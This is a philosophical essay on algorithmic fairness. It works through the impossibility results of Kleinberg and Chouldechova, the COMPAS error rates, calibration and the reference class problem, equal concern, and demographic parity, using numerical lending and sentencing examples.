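Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is that the scores are calibrated within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who don't have it. The last two conditions are versions of equalized odds for scores.

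The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of applicants who would default and y the average score of those who would repay. By assumption, both numbers are the same in each group. Because the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay. The group's average score is therefore its base rate p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

For the bank's two groups this gives

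0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so every defaulter must score exactly 0 and every repayer exactly 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have other solutions. For example, the bank could give everyone the base rate as a score, which would meet all three conditions but wouldn't help it distinguish repayers from defaulters. Even with equal base rates, a given predictor may still fail to meet the conditions, as the coin example showed.

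In this theorem, perfect prediction depends on the data as well as the algorithm. People with the same recorded characteristics must all have the same outcome, because no method can tell them apart. The result still holds if the predictor uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

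Chouldechova proves a similar result for yes-or-no forecasts, using an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of positive forecasts that are right.

Suppose the bank's forecasts have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, the bank approves 48 of the 60 applicants who would repay. Since these are 80% of its approvals in that group, it also approves 12 of the 40 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.30. In group B, it approves 24 of the 30 who would repay and 6 of the 70 who would default, a false positive rate of about 0.086. A defaulter in group A is three and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in group B, although approved applicants are equally likely to repay in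 both groups.

The bank could keep the PPV at 0.8 and lower group A's false positive rate to 0.086, but only by raising the group's false negative rate to 77%, which means refusing about 46 of the 60 people in group A who would repay. When predictive values are equal and base rates differ, the bank can choose which error rate differs between the groups, but it usually can't equalize both.

Equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold at unequal base rates even when prediction is imperfect. If PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and so is the false positive rate, whatever the base rate. For example, a cautious bank might lend to 30 of the 60 repayers in group A, 15 of the 30 in group B, and no defaulters. It would satisfy both criteria while wrongly refusing 45 people. Chouldechova's result therefore has a slightly wider exception than Hedden's summary suggests. Also requiring negative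 forecasts to be equally reliable would exclude this bank, since 57% of the people it refuses in group A would default, compared with 82% in group B.

Chouldechova argues that the error rates ProPublica criticized follow directly from using a tool with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. We can use the identity to check how much of the gap this explains. On ProPublica's uncorrected counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Of the three factors in the identity, the odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as large for Black defendants, the PPV term was 0.85 times as large, and the share of reoffenders flagged was 1.38 times as large. The difference in base rates therefore contributed most to the gap, but COMPAS also widened it by flagging a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (72% against 52%). If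 Black defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 38%, compared with the actual 45% and with 23% for white defendants.

This calculation divides up the gap but does not explain its cause. The base rates are rates of new arrests, so unequal policing may have produced part of the difference. The gap also does not depend on ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics considered too low. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at a much higher cutoff.

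### A tie between equalized odds and calibration

One advantage Hardt and colleagues claim for equalized odds is that it always permits a perfectly accurate predictor. Calibration and predictive parity also permit one, so this is no reason to prefer equalized odds to either of them. When a predictor is imperfect and base rates differ between groups, a bank or court usually has to give up at least one of these criteria. A perfect predictor would satisfy all three, so the premise doesn't help decide which to give up. Someone who accepts even the strong claim that no predictor can be fairer than a perfect one could still take either side in the COMPAS dispute.

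Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can harm people. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk score a sentence 12 months longer than it gives everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by 12 months multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. This is a serious harm, but Hedden and others deny that it makes the predictor unfair. Settling whether it does takes further argument about how error rates relate to fairness. Loi and colleagues think the answer depends on what justifies unequal treatment in the decision at hand.

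### Whether a score means the same thing in every group

Hedden supports calibration by considering what a score is evidence for. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment in one group and 50% in the other, a lender who sees the score should draw different conclusions depending on the applicant's group. To Hedden, this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Kleinberg and colleagues add the practical worry that a decision-maker who knows the scores are miscalibrated has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

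Hedden suggests in a footnote that fairness may require only that a given score correspond to the same chance of the outcome in each group. Whether the score matches that chance would then be a matter of accuracy. A lender whose scores were 10 points too low for everyone would be making a mistake, but not one that favored either group.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The table below gives the share of people who have the outcome in each of eight equally sized groups.

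| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because the average in each row is 80%. It is also calibrated by age. But it is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men have the outcome and only 67.5% of the women do. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has an 80% chance if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Philosophers call the question of which group's statistics to apply to an individual the reference class problem. Hu argues that people who say calibrated scores "mean the same thing" assume an answer to this problem without defending it. If a judge knew the right group for each defendant, she could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to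 provide.

Stewart uses groups of one person to show that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. Hu reaches the same conclusion by grouping the people an imperfect predictor is wrong about. Computer scientists have developed "multicalibration", which calibrates scores within a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but notes that some groups will remain miscalibrated as long as the predictor makes errors.

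A score can be calibrated by race and still mean something different for Black and white people of the same sex. In Hu's example, among women who score 8, 70% of Black women and 65% of white women have the outcome. Among men who score 8, the figures are 90% and 95%. The differences cancel out when we combine the sexes. This is a problem for a defender of calibration who replies that fairness concerns only a few socially important groups, so that calibration by race is enough to rule out racial unfairness. The defender could require calibration for every combination of race and sex, but would then need to say why age, disability or neighborhood should not count as well.

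Hu criticizes this justification for calibration, but the argument doesn't imply that calibration is useless. It also doesn't favor equalized odds, since Hu thinks the reference class problem affects other group criteria too. For example, a predictor's error rates can be equal for Black and white defendants but differ between men and women.

### Whether errors reveal unequal concern

Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, rather than on the outcomes those groups receive. A decision-maker's attitudes to each kind of error determine the threshold at which they act, so caring less about one group can lead to a different threshold for that group.

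To see how this works for a bank, let c be the cost it assigns to lending to someone who defaults and d the cost it assigns to refusing someone who would repay. Lending to an applicant with a chance r of repaying has an expected cost of (1 − r)c, and refusing has an expected cost of rd. Lending is better if

r > c / (c + d)

If the bank considers wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally bad, it approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. If it considers wrongly refusing someone from group B only half as bad as wrongly refusing someone from group A, its threshold for group B rises to two thirds. It would then refuse an applicant from group B with a 60% chance of repaying, who would have good reason to resent the refusal.

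Auditors often can't observe a decision-maker's attitudes or thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in this ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. The result can depend on whether the ratio uses error counts or error rates. The next table compares the bank's ordinary predictor, which satisfies equalized odds, with the one with a PPV of 0.8 in both groups.

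| Measure | Equalized odds: A | Equalized odds: B | Predictive parity: A | Predictive parity: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 8 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Repayers refused | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Ratio of the numbers | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of the error rates | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

The ordinary predictor looks suspicious only if we compare numbers of errors, and the other one only if we compare error rates. So the idea of equal concern doesn't by itself favor equalized odds, although the encyclopedia groups that idea with views that focus on error rates.

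Predictive parity doesn't guarantee a similar balance of errors either. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes an algorithm whose forecasts were equally reliable for Black and white offenders. The groups' base rates differed only modestly, but the algorithm made about 4.2 false positives for every false negative among Black offenders and about 3.1 false negatives for every false positive among white offenders.

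A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives may have an innocent explanation. In the coin example the ratios differ between the rooms, although the algorithm applies the same threshold to everyone. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants and about three for every four among white defendants, with the same cutoff for both. On Babic and Johnson King's theory, these ratios are a reason to investigate. A court that used accurate scores and one threshold could answer that it had given everyone's errors the same weight.

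A perfect predictor removes this evidence, because there are no errors to compare and changing the threshold doesn't change the decisions. A bank that cared much less about group B would lend to the same people as a bank that cared equally about everyone. If fairness depends on how much a lender cares about each group, a lender with a perfect predictor can still be unfair, even though its decisions don't show it.

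### Consistency with how we judge human decisions

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that we should hold algorithms and human decision-makers to the same standards, and that doing so counts against requiring calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, an earlier version of the argument, describes a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past sexism has kept women from gaining relevant experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee has a 90% chance of judging each applicant correctly, regardless of gender.

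On average, the committee judges 194 men to be qualified, of whom 162 are, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. A positive verdict is therefore right 84% of the time for men and 27% of the time for women. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers applications that differ only in whether the name sounds male or female. This committee would pass, because it would treat the two applications alike. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that it isn't biased, and points out that these three claims cannot all be true:

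1. Poor calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Poor calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

To support the first claim, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines that the committee starts giving every man five extra points for being male. If the verdicts on men remained more reliable than those on women, men could still complain of poor calibration while benefiting from blatant favoritism. The second claim is supported by a case in which a committee and a computer reach the same verdict on every applicant. It would be strange if an applicant could complain of bias by one but not the other. Lippert-Rasmussen also concludes that it makes no relevant difference that punishment harms people or that the state carries it out.

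Lippert-Rasmussen suggests replacing the third claim with the view that poor calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it results from a difference in base rates. He is more confident that the two contexts need the same standard than about what that standard should be. He doesn't conclude that equal error rates (which he calls "parity") are the right criterion, and allows that perhaps neither calibration nor parity defines fairness.

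The demand for consistency is persuasive, but the hiring example is weaker against Hedden than it first appears. The committee gives yes-or-no verdicts, and Hedden already denies that these have to be equally reliable across groups. He thinks fairness may instead require calibration of scores that people read as probabilities. If the committee reported that every applicant it approved had an 84% chance of being qualified, it would be seriously wrong about the women, and that error would be less obviously harmless.

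The example also combines two issues, unequal reliability and the use of gender as evidence. With the evidence it has, the committee could make its verdicts equally reliable only by demanding more from women than from men, and many people object to using gender this way. Few would object if it could get the same result by checking references more carefully, so some of the resistance to calibration here may be resistance to using gender as evidence. A perfect committee would avoid both issues by approving the 180 men and 20 women who are qualified. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but because of past sexism it would still approve 36% of the men and 4% of the women.

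### Demographic parity without the premise

Some readers will think that a gap of 36% to 4% is unfair even if every verdict is correct. They reject the weak claim, and with it the argument that demographic parity can't be a requirement because a perfect predictor violates it. But removing an argument against parity doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt it. For example, the bank's perfect predictor also violates a rule that the bank must approve people from group B at exactly twice the rate of people from group A. Rejecting the premise would remove that objection to the rule without making the rule any more plausible.

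If a perfect predictor can be unfair, then satisfying equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration together does not guarantee fairness, because a perfect predictor satisfies all three. Wachter and colleagues use this point when they call such criteria bias preserving. One or more of the criteria may still be necessary for fairness.

Someone can also reject parity without the premise. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so calibrated scores can't have equal averages when base rates differ. (They say the same of the two balance conditions, but a predictor that gives everyone the same score meets both conditions and has equal averages.) Anyone who accepts Hedden's argument for calibration therefore has a reason to reject parity in average scores.

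This reason doesn't extend to approval rates. Suppose group A has 50 applicants who score 0.9 and 50 who score 0.3, while group B has 50 who score 0.6 and 50 who score 0. If the scores are calibrated, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 50 people from each group. Its scores are calibrated and its approvals satisfy demographic parity, a combination that a perfect predictor couldn't achieve with these base rates.

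The positive case for parity has to come from a view about what groups are owed. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connects parity with "collectivist egalitarianism", which seeks equality between groups, not only between individuals. It mentions the standard objections that parity ignores merit and reduces efficiency. Against the second, it cites a review by the economists Holzer and Neumark, who found the evidence that affirmative action is inefficient "weak at best". But that evidence comes from employers who judge applicants imperfectly. An employer with a perfect predictor would have to make deliberate mistakes to equalize selection rates between groups with different base rates.

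This kind of egalitarianism may also call for something other than parity. Suppose two groups are equally large, but 400 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a company. If the company hires 10% of each, it satisfies parity among applicants, but group B gets only a fifth of the jobs. This would not satisfy people who want groups to have equal shares of good jobs. They might do more good by finding out why so few members of group B apply than by requiring parity.

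The case for parity is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Chouldechova thinks parity suits jobs and university places, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. A group may reasonably want a larger share of a benefit such as jobs, but detention is a burden, and a court could achieve parity by jailing more harmless people from the group it now detains less often, which would help nobody in the other group.

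Past injustice doesn't always justify parity, as the example of the congenital disorder showed. A justification would also have to explain how close the approval rates should be. Hertweck and colleagues note that an institution can enforce parity fully or only in part, for example to balance it against other moral aims. Someone who insists on exact equality needs to explain why the bank with perfect forecasts should make 10 more mistakes to close the last 10 points of the gap.
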